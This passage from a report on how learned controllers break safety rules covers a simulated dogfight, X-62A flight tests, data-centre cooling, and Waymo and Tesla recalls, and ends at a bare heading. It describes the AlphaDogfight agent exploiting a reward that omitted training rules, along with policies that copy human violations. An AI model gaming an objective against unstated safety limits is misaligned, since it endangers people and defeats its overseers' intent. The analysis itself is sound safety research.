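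The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These flights show that the policies can work on hardware, but all the breach rates, including the H1's 10.04 breaches per second, come from simulation.

The researchers also trained with a weaker constraint than the one they wanted. They aimed to limit the chance of any breach in an episode, but training on that directly tended to stall, so they limited a discounted total cost instead. Their formula converts a limit on this cost into a limit on the chance of a breach. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, with their discount of 0.99 and a 10% target, that limit is about 300%, which guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose and that the policies did better in practice.

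### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, the American military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the software company Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot in all five fights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, attribute Heron's success in the final to aggressive and accurate "forward gun attacks", in which it fired at an opponent coming towards it. GTRI, a research institute that also competed, describes this as a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots don't typically use.

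Some reports also claimed that human pilots are not allowed to attack this way in training, and the evidence supports them. Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that pilots at the event said Heron's near-collisions would violate training regulations. The U.S. Navy's training guide *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* states that "head-on guns are prohibited", sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking a target with guns, and requires pilots to keep 500 feet between aircraft at all times.

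Banger flew for the U.S. Air Force, which has its own manual, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), so the U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* doesn't establish exactly which Air Force rule Heron's tactics would have broken. According to the Navy guide, the 500-foot rule applies in training, and in real combat pilots must also consider what the enemy can do.

The contest's scoring encouraged these attacks. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it from the point of view of the team that came second. A program damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

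D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The simulator gave no other reward. Damage therefore accumulated fastest at 500 feet, half the Navy's minimum range for tracking with guns. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed, 36% of the available damage comes between 1,000 and 500 feet, a fifth of the distance over which they can score.

A program also lost if it flew below 1,000 feet, but the reward had no term for the danger a head-on pass poses to a real crew. One of Heron's engineers told Sandboxx News that its program would accept a head-on pass if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill, and that the company could adjust the program to give more weight to its own safety. Heron's program had learned a tactic that scored well under a reward that left out the training rules, and it broke no rule of the contest.

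The 5–0 result is weak evidence about real combat. DeMay and colleagues note that the programs had perfect information about both aircraft, which they call unrealistic. Banger also had to fight wearing a virtual-reality headset.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA then moved from simulation to the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. Two pilots on board could take over. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

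In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said that the earlier simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added such rules before live flying. Johns Hopkins APL, which built the AlphaDogfight simulator, also wrote the software that connects each AI agent to the X-62A. It built training rules and safety protocols into this software and monitored them before flights.

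Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives two of the limits. The crew had to call "knock it off" and stop a fight if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of each other. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the floor had been 1,000 feet and guns had scored at a separation of 500 feet.

Early in the flight tests, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, but in its account the company doesn't make clear whether this agent was developed from Heron's 2020 winner.

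The main claim about compliance is that there were "no violations of the training rules" during the test campaign. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* attributes this statement to Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School, where the flights took place. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* attributes the same claim to DARPA. Both reports rely on organisations that ran the programme, so they don't independently confirm each other. Shield AI describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority, but this is a goal rather than a count of violations.

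The record is far too short to support FLYING Magazine's claim that the AI flew just as safely as a human pilot. Even if each flight had a 13% chance of a violation, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 21 flights in a row without one. The number of flights is also unclear. DefenseScoop gives 21 as the total up to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began.

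The record covers more than one version of the controller, since the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the campaign. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose own agents also flew on the X-62A, its team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Engineers decided what to change and retrained the agents between flights, not in the air. The early flights therefore provide little evidence about the agents that flew later.

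DefenseScoop reports that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said that the pilots on the earlier flights never had to take control away from the AI. But a crew can stop a fight with a "knock it off" call before anyone needs the switch, so we would need the number of such calls and the reasons for them to judge how close the agents came to their limits. The results of the dogfights are classified, so we also can't tell whether the agents gave up any fighting performance to obey the rules.

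Aerospace America describes Have Remy, a later project on the same aircraft. Air Force students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge simulated missiles and flew at least five of the agents on about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew supervised the agent and took over once it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded its safety parameters. The participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight, but that conclusion doesn't depend on how often the agents exceeded their safety parameters.

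One agent surprised its crew without any reported breach. To turn left, it banked right and pushed the stick forward, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back. A count of violations would miss this, even though unpredictable flying makes it harder for a safety pilot to judge when to step in.

### Cooling plant

Industrial cooling allows more time to correct errors, because temperatures in a large plant usually change over minutes. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described an early system. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

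Google's data centre control system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local controller then checked them again. Operators could take back control at any time, and the plant could also return automatically to its ordinary rules. Google kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system received more data.

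DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, to test reinforcement learning in two commercial facilities. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9% at one and 13% at the other. They say the main difficulties included meeting the constraints, learning from past data and measuring the results.

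These percentages measure energy savings and don't show how safe the controller was. A plant could save 13% while staying well within its temperature limits, or while repeatedly breaching them and handing control back to its old controller. Distinguishing these cases would require the number of breaches and handovers and the hours each controller ran. Two sites are also too few to show how savings or breaches would vary across other buildings.

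Handing back control is a much stronger protection in a cooling plant than in a dogfight. If the AI chooses a poor setting in the plant, an operator may have several minutes to notice the temperature rising and switch to the old controller, whereas a pilot in a nose-to-nose pass at 2,000 feet has about a second to react.

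## Defect filings and investigations of self-driving cars

Many self-driving cars on public roads have no safety driver. If one breaks a rule, the company may find out from its logs, and the public may find out from a bystander's video. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible safety defects, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report. A recall for a software fault rarely requires a trip to the garage, because the company can send out an update.

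The table lists five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 for cars that broke traffic rules or drove into danger.

| Subject | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, already complete |
| Flooded lanes | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with no final fix |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes |
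| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with no final fix |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, already complete |

Each recall covers every car with the affected software, so the vehicle numbers don't show how many cars misbehaved. The explanations in the reports are Waymo's own. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. Any causes it disclosed are in the descriptions and chronologies.

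### How the cars came to pass school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Drivers must generally stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company acknowledged that some of its cars had stopped or begun to stop for a bus and then driven on too early. It described the following sequence:

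1. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
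4. The car then drove on to clear the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The features in step 1 had not caused this behaviour before the release. A change to one part of the system made another, unchanged part unsafe. This could happen even if the new predictions were more accurate on average, as long as the remaining errors occurred near school buses.

Waymo's remedy changed the system's priorities so that clearing the way no longer ranked above staying put for a bus with active signals. Waymo also made other changes to how its cars behave around school buses, but it did not specify whether it had corrected the predictions. Better predictions might also have prevented the failure, because a car that didn't seem to be blocking anything would have had no reason to move. The replay method of Wan and colleagues, which substitutes perfect predictions, would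 therefore probably have attributed the failure to the predictor rather than to the priorities that Waymo changed.

Waymo says it trains its driving network end to end and uses an AI-based layer to check proposed paths. Learned models therefore probably contributed to the predictions, but Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the predictor or the yielding features were learned. If they were, the remedy deserves less confidence, because engineers can't confirm that they have reversed a learned priority by reading it, as they could with a hand-written one. They can only test whether the retrained car stays where it is, and their tests may miss situations in which it moves.

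### From the first incident to the recall

The first case Waymo knew of occurred on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it did not lead to a citation.

On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus, and a video of it reached the news. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the left side past the stop arm. This may be the same event Waymo described, but Waymo gave no location and said the car slowed, not that it stopped.

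NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that single report. It thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the update reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

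The school district in Austin, Texas, found more incidents in footage from its bus cameras. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Topka asked whether the company would do so and whether it planned a recall. In one incident, a Waymo passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter (reported in Michigan Public, 2025).

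According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer said that five violations came after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November. These violations don't necessarily show that the update failed, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes the company as saying that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo added that it believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance.

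### Incidents after the fix

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, including some after the recall. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. The explanation in Waymo's recall report can't account for any of those nine that happened before the August release.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry on 23 January. The NTSB is a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements but can't order recalls. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update.

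A school bus had stopped on an undivided road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, four other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo's software prompted a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises driverless cars, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same.

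The car had stopped correctly, and it moved only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The November update's change of priorities would probably not have helped, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to get out of the bus's way. A safety filter might have helped if it had kept the car still whenever the sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replied. But with such a filter, a false detection could leave the car stranded, and remote agents are there partly to resolve doubtful detections.

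NHTSA had asked about this nearly six weeks earlier, in a letter of 3 December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It asked what criteria the software and the remote agents used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus, and how many times each car had encountered one, a count needed to calculate a failure rate.

For each incident, the agency asked for video, the paths the software had planned, and the movements it had predicted for other road users. These records would let an investigator distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong answer by a remote agent, which can look identical from outside the car. In March 2026, the NTSB was still working to determine the probable cause of the Austin incidents.

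On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the recall update. NHTSA will also assess what caused these later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

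Without that total, we can't conclude that the fix had no effect just because most incidents came after it. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025 and 30 in the next 50 weeks, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. School holidays and changes in fleet size would also affect the comparison.

Waymo's reply has a gap as well. Incidents can continue without citations, as the company's first known case did not lead to one.

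### Flooded lanes, ramp signs and cones

A car can enter a dangerous place because its software didn't recognise the danger, or because the software recognised it and the car went ahead anyway. Two of Waymo's filings from spring 2026 help distinguish these cases.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The software had detected the possible hazard, but the car's response was too weak. Waymo did not disclose how likely the software estimated it was that the water was too deep, or what factors counted against stopping. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

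The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This makes encounters with floods rarer but doesn't change what a car does when it reaches one. A burst water main on a dry day could still lead to the same mistake. In May, NHTSA told Waymo it still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report.

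Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones.

Authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo didn't have to rely only on the cars' ability to read signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had added operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

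On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. These events are harder to interpret because Waymo said the system had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

That wording could describe a car that recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, or one that did not recognise the zone. It could also describe a combination of uncertain recognition and a low penalty for entering, as in the closed-lane example.

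In that example the car was trying to save time, but the Bay Area cars may have been trying to avoid a danger. A rulebook that ranked avoiding crashes above respecting lane closures could have led to the same behaviour, which would sometimes be the right choice. Waymo did not identify the other hazards, so outsiders can't judge whether avoiding them justified driving where people might be working.

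The seven entries may not be independent failures either, because the cars all ran the same generation of software. If several of them reached the same closure in similar conditions, they would probably all have made the same mistake, whereas human drivers would have reacted differently.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is useful because the software doesn't have to be certain.

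Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and made it easier for remote agents to help a car that had entered such a zone. Because Waymo changed recognition and priority together, no one could tell from better results which of the two had caused the problem in May.

### The return to freeways and California's order

By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes three cars that entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

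At about the same time, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The DMV noted that this happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the events of May.

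To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

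On 19 November, Waymo filed the two further recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy. The statement doesn't make clear whether the cars had again failed to recognise closures or had recognised them but given them too little weight.

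Continuing to drive in a closed lane is a separate failure from entering it. According to imitation learning theory, a mistake does much less harm if the controller can recover from it quickly. A car that enters a closed lane by accident might still stop or leave before it reaches the workers. The June update was supposed to help by making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

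Eleven incidents in 40 days show that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced it. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many they entered. Rivers's figures also start on 1 October, so they leave out the first three months after the cars returned to freeways.

### A police officer out of sight

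The other recall of 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished installing a fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

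A controller has to remember an officer's signal to stop, because the signal still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer. A red light usually stays visible for as long as it applies, so a policy that responded only to what its sensors detected at each moment could obey red lights and still drive off as soon as the officer was hidden. Waymo's statement leaves open whether its software lost track of the signal, or kept track of it and wrongly calculated that it no longer applied.

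### Tesla's red lights and school zones

Tesla's main system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a human driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, and Tesla says it does not make a car autonomous. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using the system, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. The agency began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By early December 2025, it had counted about 80 violations and sent Tesla a detailed list of questions.

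The 58 reports came from a population of about 2.9 million cars, and many were complaints from owners. A driver who brakes in time to prevent a violation may have nothing to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the software makes such mistakes. When a supervised car runs a red light, the driver has also failed to prevent it, perhaps because the driver had too little warning.

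Tesla says its software is almost entirely learned, so investigators may not find a separate component responsible for obeying traffic lights.

NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, where a lower limit applies at certain times. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened the case on 9 October, covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The agency lists four reports and no crashes, and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. Four reports justify checking the allegation, but they are little evidence of how widespread the behaviour is.

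### Programmed and copied rule-breaking

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its engineers had programmed them to break a rule by rolling through some all-way stops. The feature, part of the test version of Full Self-Driving, let a car roll through at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the speed limit on every road into the junction was 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature. Because the engineers had written down the conditions for a rolling stop, they knew exactly what to disable, and they did so with a software update.

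A policy trained on human driving can learn the same habit without anyone programming it. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes Tesla's early work on a planner that learned from videos of its customers' driving. It notes that more than 95% of human drivers creep through stop signs.

If 95% of the drivers in a set of recordings roll through a stop sign at 5 mph and the other 5% stop, a policy that reproduces both behaviours in proportion will stop one time in 20. A policy trained to minimise the squared error in speed will instead learn the average, 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 mph, and never stop. Both policies meet their training objective but break the law at nearly every stop sign. Engineers have to change the training data, penalise rolling stops in further training, or add a safety filter that forces a full stop, because the rolling stop is not a separate feature they can switch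 off.

Dagda and colleagues' simulated car copied its expert's speeding on ice in this way. But that expert was a program, and the experiment doesn't show how often cars on the road copy human drivers' violations.

According to Isaacson, Tesla had people grade the videos and trained the planner on those in which the driver handled the situation well. Choosing the data this way can introduce another error. Drivers who stop completely at a stop sign may do so mainly because another car is crossing. A policy trained only on their videos could learn to stop for the other car and ignore the sign. Tests at empty junctions would reveal this problem, but tests at busy ones would not.

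Bad examples from human drivers can be common even for rules that protect children. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the stopped school bus, so a recording of that street would have contained five examples of breaking the rule. But imitation doesn't seem to explain why the Waymo passed the bus, because it stopped by itself and moved only after the remote agent answered. Waymo's recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones don't cite imitation either. Waymo's reward-based training in simulation can also correct habits that the model has picked up from people.

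Imitation is a more plausible explanation for some of the allegations against Tesla than for others. Human drivers often speed in school zones but much less often drive straight through a light that has been red for some time. A robotaxi that speeds past a school could therefore be copying people, but it could also have misread the sign or failed to work out that the lower limit was in force. The car's logs could help distinguish these explanations. If the software registered the lower limit and the car still exceeded it, the car did not misread the sign, and a copied habit or too small a penalty for speeding would be a more likely cause.

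## Fleet statistics and comparison with human drivers

Defect filings can explain how a car broke a rule, but they rarely show how often cars do it. Calculating a rate requires both the number of events and the number of miles driven or opportunities for the event. Waymo publishes both numbers for crashes. For most other departures, outsiders have only a partial count of events.

### Waymo's crash comparison

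Waymo's own researchers compared the crash rates of human drivers with those of its cars over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

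The researchers built the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They took police crash records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates.
2. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's cars used, which excluded freeways.
3. They raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.
4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary from place to place.

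The third step favours Waymo, but Waymo's rate is lower even without it. The human rate would then be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, which might explain part of the gap. But Waymo cites a 25-million-mile insurance study that compared its cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, and injury claims were still 90% lower for Waymo's cars.

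### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. They read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

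The table gives injury crashes per million miles in both analyses. Waymo's overall figures also include Atlanta.

| Area | Human drivers (Waymo) | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) | Waymo cars (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 0.39 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.00 |
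| All areas | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.28 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues average over an urban area that includes Oakland.

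If we compare Waymo's count for its own cars with the lower human rate, the reduction in San Francisco falls from 90% to 47%, so Waymo's cars still do better than human drivers. This comparison understates the reduction, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might not report to the police.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too.

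Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. They couldn't calculate crash rates for other robotaxi companies, which don't publish enough mileage data. They warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".

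A car that handles intersections well can still have a high share of its crashes there if it avoids most other kinds of crash. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026), in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, studied 555 crashes involving cars from Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. About 69% happened at intersections, compared with 35% of human drivers' crashes, and they suggest that intersections are harder for automated cars. However, Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404.

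### Few crashes, repeated departures

A fleet can crash rarely and still break the same rule repeatedly, because most violations don't end in a crash. Waymo's cumulative mileage rose from just over 220 million miles in March (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million in June, or roughly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its cars would have about 2.7 injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance.

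If the fleet also broke some rule 100 times a week, and each breach had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, the 5,200 breaches a year would add about one injury crash every ten weeks. That would change the 82% reduction by less than a percentage point, so the breaches would hardly show up in the crash statistics.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas before suspending it in November (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) is therefore compatible with the company's crash figures.

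The rate of these departures is hard to establish. If the fleet was still driving 4 million miles a week in the autumn, the 11 known closed-lane entries in 40 days come to about one per 2 million miles. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, where a car can't enter a closed freeway lane. To compare Waymo with human drivers, we would need to know how many closures each group encountered.

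### Parking tickets and notices of noncompliance

Tickets are the most plentiful public record of rule-breaking by driverless cars. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026.

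Over roughly the same period, Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200. Tickets per car therefore rose by only about 20%, and fleet growth explains most of the increase in tickets. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to expand its whole fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000. Its ticket count could therefore grow fivefold with no change in how the cars behave.

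Ticket counts also depend on where parking officers patrol. Maxwell reports that 577 of the San Francisco tickets came from one stretch of road near Pier 39. The counts are a poor measure of danger too, because the most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for vehicles such as tour buses.

Moving violations are more relevant to safety, but driverless cars in California had largely gone unpenalized for them, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the company when they see an apparent violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to send the officer's notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as potentially dangerous.

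These notices cover only violations that an officer saw and chose to write up. An increase in notices could mean that the cars are driving worse, that more of them are on the road, or that officers have become used to the form. According to a California State Assembly paper, the reported incidents of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic are also probably a fraction of the total.

### Disengagement reports

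For years, researchers relied on California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when a test car's safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern, or when the system hands back control.

The best-known analysis, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018), examined 5,328 disengagements by 144 cars between September 2014 and November 2016. A program sorted the disengagements by cause, using key phrases in the companies' descriptions, and attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide what to do.

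That category was broad enough to include takeovers that Waymo had logged as responses to "a recklessly behaving road user", on the reasoning that the car should have handled the situation. The sample was also skewed, with Mercedes-Benz and Bosch producing almost two-thirds of the disengagements in 0.4% of the miles, while Waymo had 9% of the disengagements in 95% of the miles. The 64% therefore mostly reflects two companies' early prototypes and can't be applied to cars on the road in 2026.

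A count of disengagements can also include cases with no departure and miss cases where one occurred. A cautious safety driver may take over before the car breaks any rule, and an inattentive one may let the car run a stop sign without touching the controls.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits, which cover commercial robotaxi services.

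In the same announcement, the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, including notices of noncompliance, system failures, immobilised cars, miles driven and crashes. Companies would also report hard braking during tests, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

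A braking threshold is more consistent than a safety driver's judgement, but this one would miss the departures in Waymo's recalls, because a car that drives steadily past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane doesn't brake hard. The measure would also leave out slower city streets and all commercial service.

State crash records are also incomplete. In January 2025, a six-car crash damaged a Waymo car and killed a person in another vehicle. The Frisc found that Waymo had not reported the crash to the DMV. Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses federal crash reports, so this omission doesn't necessarily affect it.

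### Human drivers and school buses

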